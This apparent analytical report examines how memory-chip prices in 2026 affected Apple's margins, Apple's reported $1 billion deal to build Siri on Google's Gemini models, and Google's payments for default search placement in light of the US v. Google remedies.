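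Apple's finance chief, Kevan Parekh, said that memory explained more than 100 percent of the fall in margin between March and June. Memory's effect was larger than the whole fall because other factors, such as cheaper components of other kinds, raised the margin. *Apple Flags Holiday Margin Drop as Memory Pricing Turns Unprecedented* (Blake, 2026) reports that Parekh attributed the drop forecast for December mainly to memory and partly to the cost of rolling out the new Siri. Ternus expected memory prices to keep rising after December, while Apple's stock of older, cheaper chips runs down.

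That stock was unusually large for Apple, which had long kept very little in store. Its inventories were $11.09 billion in June, up 87 percent in a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Apple CEO Tim Cook says the company is fighting 'a hundred-year flood'*. Its firm orders to manufacturers rose by another $33 billion between June and September.

### How much of the bill buyers paid

Apple doesn't publish what it spends on memory, so any estimate is rough. Culpium's *Inside Apple's Chipflation Dilemma*, which draws on conversations with suppliers, forecast that memory would reach as much as a third of the component cost of many Apple devices during 2026. Apple's products cost $47.15 billion to make and deliver in the June quarter. If memory made up between a fifth and a third of that, it cost Apple between $9 billion and $16 billion. The actual figure is probably in the lower half of that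 range, since the $47.15 billion also includes assembly and shipping.

We can estimate from the price rises how Apple and its customers split the increase in costs. Macs and iPads brought in $16.6 billion in the June quarter. The two laptops above went up by 17 and 18 percent, but other models may have risen less. If the average rise was 10 percent and sales held up, buyers paid an extra $1.7 billion in the September quarter. Without that money, Apple's revenue would have been $112.8 billion, and at the March quarter's margin its costs would have been $57.2 billion. Its actual costs, leaving out the refunds, were about $60.8 billion. The increase was therefore about $3.6 billion, of which buyers paid a little under half and Apple the rest. If the average price rise was 15 percent, buyers paid about 60 percent of the increase in costs.

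Both figures leave out most of the iPhone price increase, which came in the last weeks of the quarter. Apple probably sells about 90 million iPhones in a holiday quarter, so each $50 added to the average price would bring in about $4.5 billion. In June, iClarified (2026) reported that Wamsi Mohan of Bank of America expected a $100 rise on new iPhones and another $100 on the Pro models. Even with a smaller rise, customers would be paying most of the extra cost by December.

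Apple's gross profit kept growing in dollars. Leaving out the refunds, it was about $53.7 billion in the September quarter, up from $48.4 billion a year earlier. Apple also generated $136 billion of free cash flow in its 2026 financial year. An analyst quoted in *Apple Q4 financials* (Evans, 2026) calculated that this was more than Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon combined.

After Cook called the price rises "unavoidable", many customers asked why Apple could not absorb the cost. A commentary in Fortune (2026) answered that a shortage limits how many devices a company can make and raises the cost of each, however much cash it has. This explains why a profit-seeking company raises prices, but "unavoidable" is too strong, because Apple could have accepted a lower profit, and in part it did. Asked whether Apple aimed to protect profit in dollars or as a percentage, Cook said it followed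 no formula and weighed unit sales, revenue and margin together.

It's too early to know how many buyers the new prices put off. Apple raised the prices of both Macs and iPads, and in the September quarter Mac revenue rose 23.7 percent while iPad revenue fell 10.4 percent, according to figures collected in *Apple's Q4 2026 Results* (Tsai, 2026). Parekh attributed the iPad's fall to a strong quarter the year before. Both products were in short supply.

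### Where the money went

SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won (about $63 billion) on revenue of 104.6 trillion won (about $79 billion) in the third quarter. Its operating margin was 80 percent, compared with 67 percent for Nvidia in its October quarter. Apple had higher revenue, at $114.5 billion, but a smaller operating profit of about $35 billion.

Nearly all of this gain came from higher prices. According to Xinhua's *SK hynix smashes records in Q3 revenue, profit amid global AI boom* (2026), SK Hynix's revenue rose 328 percent in a year and its operating profit rose 632 percent. These figures imply that revenue grew by about 80 trillion won and profit by 72 trillion, so about 90 percent of the added revenue was profit. If SK Hynix had instead sold four times as many chips at the old prices, it would have spent much more on materials and factories.

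Samsung and Micron sell similar chips to many of the same customers, so their memory businesses should be getting similar prices. Samsung is unusual because it also makes phones. Expensive memory raises its phone division's costs, but its chip division more than makes up for this with the higher prices other companies pay.

The three memory makers have little reason to favour Apple. SK Hynix had sales of about $60 billion in the June quarter, and if the other two had similar sales, Apple's memory bill would have been 5 to 9 percent of the total. Apple has often forced down the prices of screens and batteries because its orders were so important to their makers. In memory, Nvidia and the cloud companies are now more important customers.

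Nvidia's advance orders have grown far more than Apple's. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* reported in August that Nvidia had committed to buy up to $160 billion of memory, including under a supply pact with SK Hynix. Memory's share was probably somewhat smaller, because $160 billion was the rise in all of Nvidia's supplier commitments between April and July. That rise was still almost five times the $33 billion that Apple added the next quarter for parts of all kinds.

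Cloud companies can also absorb high memory prices more easily than Apple. They can spread the cost of a server over the years they use it, while Apple has to record the cost of an iPhone's memory when it sells the phone.

A fourth supplier would help Apple. The obvious candidate is CXMT, a Chinese memory maker that listed on the Shanghai stock exchange in July. The Financial Times, cited by Tom's Hardware, reported that Apple had begun testing CXMT's DRAM for devices sold in China and was lobbying Washington for permission to use it more widely. Two members of Congress asked the Commerce Secretary to ban such purchases altogether. Cook told analysts that more suppliers would be good for supply, but that the effect on prices was unclear. He was right to be cautious, because a new supplier can charge as much as the others during a shortage. Apple would benefit later, once memory makers needed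 customers again.

### A separate shortage of processors

Processor supply limited Apple's iPhone and Mac sales more than memory did in mid-2026. Cook told analysts in July that the problem was the "advanced nodes", TSMC's newest manufacturing processes, which Apple needs for its own processors. He blamed Apple's forecast rather than TSMC. iPhone revenue had grown 22 percent and Mac revenue 29 percent, and Apple had not ordered enough chips for that growth.

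In an ordinary year, TSMC might have found room for a late order from Apple, one of its best customers, but Cook said the supply chain had "less flexibility" than normal. AI is a likely reason, because Nvidia's Vera Rubin accelerators are made with the same three-nanometre generation of TSMC processes as the processors in Apple's 2025 phones. *Tim Cook signed off on his final Apple earnings call* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Apple's forecast for the September quarter was below analysts' expectations and that its shares fell by as much as 8 percent in after-hours trading.

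Apple was TSMC's largest customer for many years, but Nvidia has probably taken its place. This is an estimate, because TSMC does not name its customers in its accounts. Nvidia's cost of sales was about $29 billion in the October quarter, almost double that of a year earlier. If a third of that went to TSMC, it received nearly $10 billion. TechInsights estimates in *Apple Q1 2026* (2026) that Apple shipped 61.5 million iPhones in the March quarter. At $70 per processor, which is a guess, those phones would have brought TSMC about $4 billion. Apple's other devices would have to bring in more than another $4 billion to match Nvidia.

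Apple still benefits from moving first to each new process. Snell (2026) reports in *He admit it!* that the two-nanometre lines that make its latest processors are now running, which reduces demand on the older lines. Mac and iPad supplies will probably stay short through the holidays, mostly because of the memory shortage.

### Phone makers with thinner margins

Expensive memory hurts makers of cheap phones more because it adds about the same dollar cost to a phone at any price. The table compares an iPhone at TechInsights' average wholesale price of $927 with a hypothetical $250 phone, before and after memory costs rise by $50 per phone. The starting gross margins are assumed to be 38 percent for Apple, close to its product margin in the June quarter without the tariff refunds, and 15 percent for the other maker.

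| | iPhone | Cheaper phone |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale price | $927 | $250 |
| Gross profit before the increase | $352 | $37.50 |
| Gross profit after it | $302 | −$12.50 |
| Price rise needed to restore the profit | 5% | 20% |

Apple can absorb all of the increase and still make $302 on each phone. The other company has to raise its price by 5 percent to break even on each phone, and by 20 percent to earn what it did before. It could instead use less memory, but the phone would run apps less smoothly and have little room for on-device AI models.

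TechSpot reports that memory now makes up most of the component cost of phones from Nothing, a small London company, and that global smartphone shipments recently fell to historic lows. Apple's iPhone revenue grew 22 percent in the June quarter, before any increase in iPhone prices, and Cook cited IDC figures that showed Apple gaining share. Some of this success came from the popularity of the iPhone 17, but it must have helped that rivals had to raise their prices first.

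Game console makers are in a similar position because they sell consoles for little profit and earn their money from games. Microsoft raised Xbox prices by up to $150 on the same day as Apple's June increases. Axios' *The AI price shock is here* (2026) reports Microsoft's explanation that memory and storage costs had more than doubled since the previous autumn and that consoles lack the margin to absorb this. TechSpot reports a fourfold increase in Microsoft's memory costs alone.

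Because of the shortage, device makers as a group are paying more to memory makers, while Apple is probably taking customers from other device makers. The shortage affects Apple too, but its popular devices give it more room to raise prices than almost any other memory buyer has.

### An ordinary cycle or a permanent change

The memory business has always gone through booms and busts. When prices are high, all the makers build factories at about the same time, and prices collapse when the factories open. SK Hynix made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won in 2023. If the pattern holds, an 80 percent margin is a sign of another collapse to come. In 2027, when the first part of its new plant at Yongin is due to start work, SK Hynix plans to invest much more than it did in 2026. CXMT also has new money from its share sale.

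The opposing view is that AI has changed how the industry sells its chips. Hsiao (2026) writes in *SK Hynix's record quarter* that the old pattern is, for now, giving way to a business limited by supply and governed by contracts. SK Hynix has long-term agreements with 14 large customers that cover more than half its capacity for 2027 and 2028. These agreements usually last five years, and their prices move with the market within an agreed range (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스, 분기 매출 첫 100조 돌파…영업익 83조원 '사상 최대'*). SK Hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030 because demand has spread from a few technology giants to ordinary businesses and governments, and because factories take a long time to build. Micron has warned that the shortage could worsen through 2028.

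A seller's forecast of a long shortage deserves some suspicion, since it encourages customers to sign contracts now. The contracts are better evidence, because large buyers would not promise to take memory for five years if they expected it to be cheap in two. But these buyers could all be wrong, since cloud companies and Nvidia are planning on the same growth in AI use. If that growth slowed, they would all want less memory at once. Better software could also reduce the memory each AI answer needs.

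The contracts may make prices more volatile for buyers without one. Suppose memory makers can produce 100 units, contracts cover 50, and total demand falls from 100 to 90. If contract customers still have to take their 50, open-market demand falls from 50 to 40, a drop of 20 percent instead of 10. In a shortage, the open market likewise has to absorb the entire shortfall. Phone makers that buy there would suffer most in a boom and gain most in a bust.

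The most likely outcome is a longer cycle than usual. Most of the factories that could end the shortage will open in 2027 or later, and the contracts will support the price of half of SK Hynix's output for at least a year or two after that. But an 80 percent margin gives all the makers a strong reason to expand, and the contracts don't stop them from building too much.

Apple seems to be preparing for memory prices to rise further. Analysts asked in July whether it would sign long-term agreements at fixed prices, and Cook did not answer. By November the company had taken steps to lock in supplies, according to CNA's *Apple forecasts margin drop in holiday quarter as rising memory costs bite* (2026). Those orders will look cheap if the shortage lasts until 2030, but if prices collapse sooner, Apple could still be paying high prices while its smaller rivals buy memory for less on the open market.

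## Apple's deal to build Siri on Google's Gemini models

Apple can do little about the price of memory, because the three companies that make it can sell all they produce to other buyers. AI models should be an easier market for a phone maker, because several developers have good ones and all of them want to reach iPhone owners. In January 2026 Apple picked Google's Gemini as the basis for a new Siri, reportedly for about $1 billion a year. That is less than one day of Apple's revenue, which averaged about $1.2 billion a day in the first nine months of 2026.

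### How Apple came to choose Gemini

Apple first showed a more personal Siri at its annual developer conference in June 2024 and built much of its iPhone 16 marketing around it. In March 2025 it confirmed that the features would be late, and a team under Mike Rockwell rebuilt the assistant around a large language model. Apple also settled a $250 million class action by iPhone 16 buyers over the missing features, according to the technology site The Keyword. The delay probably also weakened Apple's bargaining position, because Apple needed a working assistant sooner than any large AI developer needed its money.

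Meanwhile, Apple was comparing its own models with other developers'. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Apple had formally agreed to evaluate a custom Gemini model for parts of the new Siri, according to Particle.news' summary, *Apple to Test Google Gemini for Siri's 'World Knowledge' Search*. Apple still planned to use its own models to search users' personal data, according to Ground News' *LLM Siri With 'World Knowledge' Search Feature Coming in Early 2026*. By November, Bloomberg was reporting a price of about $1 billion a year for a model with 1.2 trillion parameters, according to Dubach's essay on Apple's AI strategy.

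Apple and Google (2026) confirmed the deal in a two-paragraph joint statement on 12 January 2026. They announced a multi-year collaboration in which Apple's next generation of models would build on Gemini and Google's cloud technology. They said Apple had concluded "after careful evaluation" that Google offered the most capable foundation. The statement did not include a price or end date, or name the other developers Apple had considered.

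The $1 billion figure therefore still comes only from press reports. Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) repeated it that day and noted that the companies had not disclosed terms. Later articles give the same number, but they seem to rely on Bloomberg's original report, so they add little evidence. The figure also describes what Apple was planning to pay in late 2025, which may differ from what it agreed to pay.

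On 8 June, Apple (2026) introduced the new assistant as Siri AI. It came out with iOS 27 on 14 September, at first as a beta in English, and Apple added more languages on 26 October. Apple did not release it on iPhones or iPads in the European Union or on any device in China.

### What runs on Google's hardware

Siri AI uses models that Apple describes as "custom-built in collaboration with Google", not the Gemini available in Google's app. Apple trained this family of five models on TPUs. According to the newsletter article *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, Apple distilled them from Gemini models, which means it trained them on the Gemini models' output.

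| Where the model runs | What it does | Whose hardware |
|---|---|---|
| On the device (two models) | Requests the device can handle alone; on the newest devices, better dictation and more expressive voices | The user's |
| Apple's data centres (two models) | Most requests that need a server; making and editing images | Apple's own chips |
| Google's data centres (one model) | Complex reasoning and tasks that take many steps | Nvidia chips in Google Cloud |

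To answer the question about the train and the dentist's appointment, the software would look up the appointment on the phone, where Apple keeps its index of the user's content. A small model on the phone might then write the answer. If the question were too hard for that model, the phone would send the request to a server.

Those servers run Private Cloud Compute, which Apple introduced in 2024. A server processes each request without storing the user's data. The design gives nobody, including Apple's engineers, special access to a running server, and it aims to stop an attacker from singling out one person's requests. Apple also publishes the software so outside researchers can check it.

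The arrangement with Google extends this system to another company's buildings for the first time. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that Apple keeps complete control of the software, and that its devices trust only servers running software that Apple has cryptographically approved. Apple also keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the system. For the parts that an attacker could use to steal data, at least two independent suppliers provide proof that the machine is running the right software, so compromising one supplier would not be enough. In June, Apple expected to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

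If the protections work, Google cannot read what people ask Siri or use the questions to sell advertisements or improve Gemini. Apple also keeps the rest of the relationship with users. The assistant carries Apple's name, and iCloud synchronises past conversations between a user's devices. Some features, such as image generation, have daily limits because they need powerful servers. Most subscribers to iCloud's paid plans get more access, according to a second June release from Apple (2026). Someone who wants to use these features more therefore pays Apple, whichever company's data centre runs them.

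Apple's own tests suggest that, without the model in Google's data centres, Siri could answer most everyday questions but perhaps not complete long tasks across several apps. Human graders preferred the new main server model, which runs on Apple's chips, to its 2025 predecessor on 64.7 percent of prompts, and preferred the old one on 8.7 percent. The Google-hosted model raised overall satisfaction with text answers by roughly another 10 percent. But Apple built both new models with Google, so the tests don't show how good Siri would be without help from Gemini.

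### Why the price looks low

Under the equal-split rule, Apple's revenue has no direct effect on the price. What matters is how much worse off Apple would be with the next-best model, and what Google gets out of the deal besides the fee. Suppose that rival developers have the same costs as Google and that competition has pushed their prices down to cost. The joint gain is then Gemini's extra value to Apple plus Google's other gains. Google should end up with half of this, but it already has its other gains, so the fee only has to make up the difference:

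**fee = Google's cost + ½ × (Gemini's extra value to Apple − Google's other gains)**

The examples below assume that supplying Apple costs Google $0.5 billion a year.

| Gemini's extra value to Apple (billions of dollars a year) | Google's other gains | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 5.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |

The simplest explanation for a $1 billion fee is the one in the top row, that Gemini is worth only $1 billion a year more to Apple than the next-best model. At its gross margin of about 47 percent, Apple earns that much gross profit on $2.1 billion of sales, or about one sale in 200. Such a small difference is believable, partly because rival models are good and partly because iPhone revenue grew 22 percent in the June quarter, when every iPhone still had the old Siri. If people buy iPhones without a good assistant, few will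 stop because the assistant is slightly worse than Gemini would make it.

Google may also have other reasons to want the deal. It gets cloud business and prestige, but little of the users, data and advertising that default placement usually brings, because the assistant carries Apple's name instead of Gemini's. According to Fortune (2026), the deal might eventually lead Apple to preinstall the Gemini app on iPhones, which would be worth much more. The deal also kept OpenAI from taking a deeper place on the iPhone, where a popular assistant could draw questions away from Google Search. But a better Siri gives iPhone owners less reason to download the Gemini app, and that loss raises the fee, as in the row with −1.

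Apple and Google's search deal makes the Gemini fee harder to interpret. Google has been paying Apple roughly $20 billion a year to be the default search engine in Safari, about twenty times the reported fee for Gemini. The two companies could shift money between the contracts, for example if Google charged less for its models in return for better terms on search. There is no public evidence that they did, but the model fee alone would not show it.

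It's also unclear whether the fee includes the computing in Google's data centres. By the earlier estimate for a rack of Nvidia chips running a model of about this size, a 1,000-token answer costs about 0.075 cents if the rack is busy a third of the time. $1 billion a year would then pay for 1.3 trillion answers, or about seven a day for each of 500 million users. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, which are common in long tasks, it would pay for only one answer per user every five or six days. The reported fee could therefore cover short questions, but probably not an assistant that spends all day working through people's inboxes. If Apple pays for the computing separately, its total bill from Google is more than $1 billion a year.

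### The earlier deal with OpenAI

Apple had already added OpenAI's ChatGPT to Siri in late 2024, letting Siri pass it a question if the user agrees. When Apple announced the feature in June 2024, Bloomberg reported that Apple was not paying OpenAI for it, because Apple considered access to its devices worth at least as much as a cash payment.

The bottom row of the fee table shows how a price of zero can make sense for both sides. ChatGPT appeared in Siri under its own name, and people who liked it could open an account and later subscribe, so OpenAI gained a lot even without a fee. Google has to take more of its reward in money because Siri's users never see Gemini.

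CRN Asia's *Why did Apple ditch OpenAI for Google* called the Gemini deal a significant setback for OpenAI, which lost its favoured place on more than two billion devices. ChatGPT is still available in the new Siri app, which opens with Siri but lets users switch at any time (Mendes, 2026). Relations had worsened by May, when iClarified (2026) reported that OpenAI was recruiting Apple engineers to build competing hardware.

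Apple gave Google the larger role in Siri only 19 months after announcing that it would include ChatGPT. OpenAI keeps the people who got used to ChatGPT and opened accounts. If Apple replaced Gemini, Google would not be left with users like these, because people can use Siri without signing up for a Google service.

### Code for replacing the model

Apple seems to have prepared early for a change of supplier. In May 2026, Bloomberg's *Apple to Let Users Choose Rival AI Models Across iOS 27 Features* reported that users would be able to pick outside models for tasks such as writing and making images, and that Apple was working on something similar for Siri. Apple built the system but did not show it at its June conference, according to The Next Web's *Why Apple built a third-party AI system for Siri*.

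In September a code analyst who uses the name pdfu found two unpublished mechanisms in iOS 27, as MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026) reported. One adds an outside model to Siri as an extension, much like ChatGPT. In a demonstration, Claude interpreted a request and handed it back to Siri, which added an entry to Apple's Reminders app. The other replaces the server model behind Siri. According to 男子ハック's *新しいSiri、「ChatGPT」や「Claude」に置き換え可能な設計か* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 can then use Siri's own tools to search and summarise email or send a message, and return the result through Siri's screen and voice.

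Neither mechanism was open to the public in September, and Apple does not appear to have switched on the second one since. The iOS 27.3 beta of 3 November opened Siri AI to outside apps for a different purpose, letting Siri do things inside an app through custom actions and multi-step skills (Levytam, 2026, *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers*). In the spring, developers will be able to submit apps that use these features. They already have more freedom in their own products. iOS 27 has a public interface that lets them replace Apple's model with another, and support for Claude and Gemini is due soon (Crosley, *Foundation Models on Private Cloud Compute*).

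The hidden code is useful to Apple even if customers never see it. In the earlier phone-maker example, having the second-best model already running was worth $1 billion a year more than merely being able to install it. Apple is between those two positions. A rival model can operate Siri's tools in a demonstration, but Apple would have to test it on a far larger scale before relying on it.

Replacing Gemini would be harder than the demonstration suggests. The mechanism replaces only the server model, and Apple would have to retrain the small models on the phone, which also come from Gemini. Apple would also want the new server model to run inside Private Cloud Compute, because sending people's emails to another company's ordinary servers would break its privacy promise. The model's developer would have to agree to that. The most demanding model runs on Nvidia's chips instead of Google's TPUs,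 which would make a switch easier because nearly every developer's models can run on Nvidia's chips.

Apple may have good reason to leave the choice of model switched off for users. As long as only Apple can change the model, its threat to switch keeps the fee down. If users could choose, some would pick Claude or ChatGPT by name, and those developers would gain the direct relationship with users that Google lacks. Apple's behaviour in Europe seems consistent with this. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large technology platforms, and complains that regulators rejected every proposal it made for supporting rival assistants safely. Apple chose to launch without Siri AI on European iPhones rather than accept the regulators' terms.

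### Paying publishers for news

Because Apple owns the assistant, users will also blame Apple if Siri gets the news wrong, and the contract with Google does not change that. MacRumors' *Apple in Talks to Pay Publishers for News Content* (2026) reports that Apple's software produced false headlines when it summarised news notifications in iOS 18, and that Apple removed the feature for more than a year.

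On 30 November 2026 Apple announced partnerships with publishers whose reporting Siri AI will use in its answers (Scire, 2026, *Apple will pay publishers to feature news in Siri AI answers*). Apple disclosed no amounts. In August, iClarified's *Apple in Talks to Pay Publishers for Siri AI News Access* (2026) had mentioned multi-year deals and a possible nine-figure budget. According to a Wall Street Journal report described in TechRepublic's *Apple in Talks to Pay Publishers for Siri AI Content*, AI companies commonly guarantee publishers a fee for broad access, but Apple proposed to pay only when Siri uses an article. Two people familiar with the deals told The Information that the money comes from a pool Apple has set aside.

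A fixed pool limits what Apple pays publishers if Siri becomes popular. For example, if the pool is $100 million a year and Siri draws on publishers' articles in a billion answers, each use earns 10 cents. If people ask four times as many questions, each use earns 2.5 cents and Apple pays no more. Its server bill, however, grows with every question. Publishers accept such terms because Siri can usually find the same news elsewhere, just as glass makers earn pennies on a laptop because they are easy to replace. The contracts are with Apple, so they would stay in place if it changed models.

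### What could happen at renewal

Dubach interprets Apple's strategy as a bet that language models will become a commodity and that the value will go to distribution and customer relationships. If that is right, Google is a supplier that Apple can replace, and the fee should stay level or fall at renewal. If rivals caught up completely and Google had no other gains, the fee under the formula would be $0.5 billion, just enough to cover the assumed cost. Apple could also divide the work among several developers or do more of it with its own models.

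Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson took the opposite view the day after the June unveiling, warning in *Apple is handing AI power to its rival Google* (2026) that Apple risks relying too much on a competitor and giving it leverage. Her colleague Austin Carr had argued in January that the partnership undercuts any claim that the iPhone has an edge in AI, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence. Powered by Google™* (2026). If Google does have leverage, it should be able to charge more at renewal or ask for concessions such as a preinstalled Gemini app or smaller search payments to Apple. It could also give its newest models to Android phones first.

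Apple's dependence on Gemini would not by itself raise the fee. If Siri AI became a major reason to buy an iPhone, Gemini would be worth far more to Apple in total, but so would any other model that did the job equally well. The fee would rise only if the next-best model fell further behind or switching became expensive. For example, if Gemini's extra value to Apple grew from $1 billion to $5 billion a year, the fee would rise to $3 billion.

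Apple's bargaining power when the contract ends depends heavily on whether it may keep using the models it distilled from Gemini, which neither company has disclosed. If it may, Siri would keep working without a new deal but would stop improving, so Apple could take its time negotiating. Otherwise, Apple would have to replace the models on hundreds of millions of devices by a fixed date, and Google could demand much more for a renewal.

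For now, Dubach's view fits the facts better, because the reported fee is low and Apple controls both the software and access to its users. But Apple agreed to that fee before it had put any Gemini-based models on its devices, so the fee is weak evidence of Apple's bargaining position at renewal. Even an unchanged fee at renewal would not settle the argument, since Google could benefit through the search contract instead.

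## Google's payments for default placement on phones and browsers

Google pays Apple far more for default placement in Safari than Apple pays Google for the models behind Siri. An iPhone with its original settings sends questions typed into the address bar to Google. Apple could send them to another search engine, so Google pays to remain the default.

### How the contract works

Google pays Apple 36 percent of its advertising revenue from searches in Safari. If a shop pays Google $2 for a click on one of these advertisements, Apple receives 72 cents. The percentage became public in November 2023, when an economist testifying for Google mentioned it in open court. The payments totaled about $20 billion in 2022, according to documents from the same case.

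Almost all of this is profit for Apple, because Google runs the search engine, sells the advertisements and collects the money, while Apple only maintains a browser that it would maintain anyway. Apple would have to sell about $53 billion of devices, at a gross margin of 38 percent, to earn the same gross profit. The payment comes to about $5 billion a quarter, which is more than the roughly $3.6 billion increase in Apple's costs in the September 2026 quarter, an increase caused mainly by memory.

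The revenue share also exposes Apple to changes in how people look things up. When a user looks something up in the ChatGPT app instead of Safari, Apple earns nothing from that search under the contract. In May 2025 Eddy Cue, who runs Apple's services business, testified that searches in Safari had fallen in April for the first time, and attributed the drop to AI. Google replied that total searches were still growing, including those from Apple devices.

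### The most Google would pay

If $20 billion was 36 percent of the revenue, Google earned about $56 billion from searches in Safari in 2022. It would not lose all of that if Apple chose another search engine. Some people would change the setting back or go to Google's website, and Google would keep the whole of the revenue from their searches. The default is therefore worth only the revenue from searches that would leave:

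**highest payment = revenue from Safari searches × share of those searches that would leave Google**

The highest percentage of search revenue Google should pay for default placement is the percentage of searches it expects to lose without it. A payment of 36 percent makes sense only if Google would otherwise lose more than a third of those searches.

| Share of Safari searches that would leave Google | Highest yearly payment (billions of dollars) |
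|---|---|
| 20% | 11 |
| 36% | 20 |
| 45% | 25 |
| 60% | 33 |
| 80% | 44 |

In 2020 modelling disclosed in the court case, Google estimated that it would lose 60 to 80 percent of searches on Apple's mobile devices if it were no longer the default. On those figures, Apple was getting 45 to 60 percent of what the default was worth to Google.

The formula leaves out the cost of running the searches, which lowers the most Google would pay. It also leaves out the benefit to Google of keeping those searches from a rival, which could use them to improve its results and attract advertisers. That benefit could make Google pay more than the searches themselves are worth, and it is why antitrust authorities object to the payments.

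### A field experiment on defaults

The best evidence on how many searches a default shifts between search engines comes from desktop computers. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) studied how Americans recruited from a paid survey site in spring 2024 chose between Google and Microsoft's Bing. About 2,350 people installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used. The results cover the 1,461 who met the study's conditions and kept the extension for two months. Of these, 96 percent started out on Google.

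To test for habit, the researchers asked one group which search engine they wanted and walked them through the settings. Only 1.2 percent of Google users chose Bing. Few people seem to use Google while knowingly preferring Bing. Choice screens on Android phones in Europe also had little effect on Google's share.

The researchers offered to pay another group to use Bing for two weeks and then asked them to choose a search engine again. Bing's share of searches over those two weeks was 31 percent among people offered $1, 64 percent at $10 and 74 percent at $25. Of the Google users who switched for $10, a third stayed with Bing after the payments ended. Two thirds of those who stayed and answered a later survey said Bing was better than they had expected, though more than half also said they had got used to it.

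A different group got $10 to switch to Bing for only two days, and nobody reminded them to switch back. Two months later, those who had taken the offer still did 46 percent of their searches on Bing. Of those asked why they had stayed, 42 percent said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort, and 38 percent said they preferred Bing.

From these results the researchers estimated a model of the American desktop market. In it, 34 percent of users never reconsider whichever search engine they have, and the effort of changing the setting hardly matters to the rest. The model can predict Google's share if some of the obstacles to switching disappeared.

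| Scenario | Google's share | Average gain per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| The market as it is | 88.9% | – |
| Everyone makes an active choice, with today's beliefs about quality | 89.1% | $5.47 |
| Everyone knows how good both engines are, but habits stay | 79.7% | $0.32 |
| Everyone knows this and makes an active choice | 75.8% | $5.92 |
| Bing is the default on every browser | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
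| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users must choose | 74.1% | $0.06 |

Real preference accounts for about 76 points of Google's 89 percent share, and mistaken beliefs about Bing account for 9 on their own. Habit alone accounts for none, because without it slightly more people would move from Bing to Google than from Google to Bing. The last 4 points come from mistaken beliefs and habit together, since a person who learns that Bing is better may still keep using Google out of habit.

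Yet the default itself is valuable. On Chrome, replacing Google with Bing as the default cuts Google's share of searches from 98.7 to 54.2 percent. If iPhone owners behaved the same way, the default in Safari would have been worth about $25 billion to Google in 2022, a little more than it paid.

The experiment covered only computers, and the results may differ on phones. Switching may take more effort on a phone, which would fit Google's higher estimate of 60 to 80 percent. The participants were also younger and better educated than most Americans, and people who take surveys for money may be unusually willing to switch for $10. Three of the five researchers have worked at Microsoft Research, and another has done litigation consulting for Google.

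### US v. Google and the limits on defaults

The US government sued Google in October 2020, and most states joined that case or filed their own. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and in the text ads beside the results. Google had about 90 percent of American searches, according to the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google*. The California Lawyers Association lists Apple, Mozilla, Samsung, Motorola, Verizon and AT&T among the companies with default deals. Android phone makers also had to accept Search in a bundle with other Google apps.

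Mehta decided on the remedies in September 2025. He refused to force a sale of Google's Chrome browser or require choice screens, and he let Google keep paying for default placement. He wrote that ending the payments would cause "substantial—in some cases, crippling" harm to the companies that receive them (reprinted in Picker's *Antitrust*, 2025). Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and gets most of its income from Google, is the obvious example.

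The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set the terms on 5 December 2025 in its *Final Judgment* (2025), which took effect 60 days later and lasts six years. Any American contract in which Google pays for the placement of Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or Gemini must now end within a year of signing. Google cannot require a phone maker to carry any of these products as a condition of getting the Play Store, Maps or another Google app. It also cannot pay phone makers or carriers to exclude rival search engines, browsers or AI products, or make its payment for one placement depend on another.

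For Apple, this means Google cannot tie its payment for Safari to a place in Siri or Spotlight, the search box on Apple's devices. Each device counts separately, so Apple could in principle sell the default on half of its iPhone 16 Pros to Google and the rest to a competitor. Google must also leave Apple free to promote rival search engines and AI products.

Google had asked for looser rules for Gemini that would let it license Maps or YouTube only to phone makers that agreed to distribute Gemini exclusively. It argued that it has no monopoly in AI assistants. Mehta refused in the accompanying *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), reasoning that Google could then repeat with Gemini what it had done with Search. The rules cover AI products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide range of topics. The Gemini app is covered, but AI features in Google Photos, for example, are not.

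Apple's multi-year deal for Gemini models probably falls outside the one-year limit, because Siri is Apple's product and Apple pays Google. But the judgment's definition of payment includes cheap licences and technical help, so if Google discounted the models in return for Apple making Gemini the default, that agreement would have to end within a year.

Google also wanted to keep signing multi-year contracts that let partners leave each year without a penalty. The enforcers answered that Google could still discourage partners from leaving, for instance by raising its payments every year. Mehta sided with the enforcers. He had found in 2024 that partners usually renewed without seriously considering an alternative, and he wanted rivals to know in advance when each contract would expire so that they could prepare a bid.

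The judgment also requires Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors and to supply them with search results, which they can use for up to 40 percent of their American queries in the first year and less after that. Allcott and colleagues predict that data sharing will do little for Bing. They estimate that with all of Google's data, the share of searches in which users click Bing's top result would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 percent, and Google's market share would not change. Mehta expects OpenAI to qualify easily, and it may gain more than Bing because it has had less time than Microsoft to build a search engine.

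### The appeals

Both sides have appealed. Google wants the appeals court to throw out the monopoly finding. The enforcers want the court to uphold it and bar Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states argue that without a ban, Google is "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

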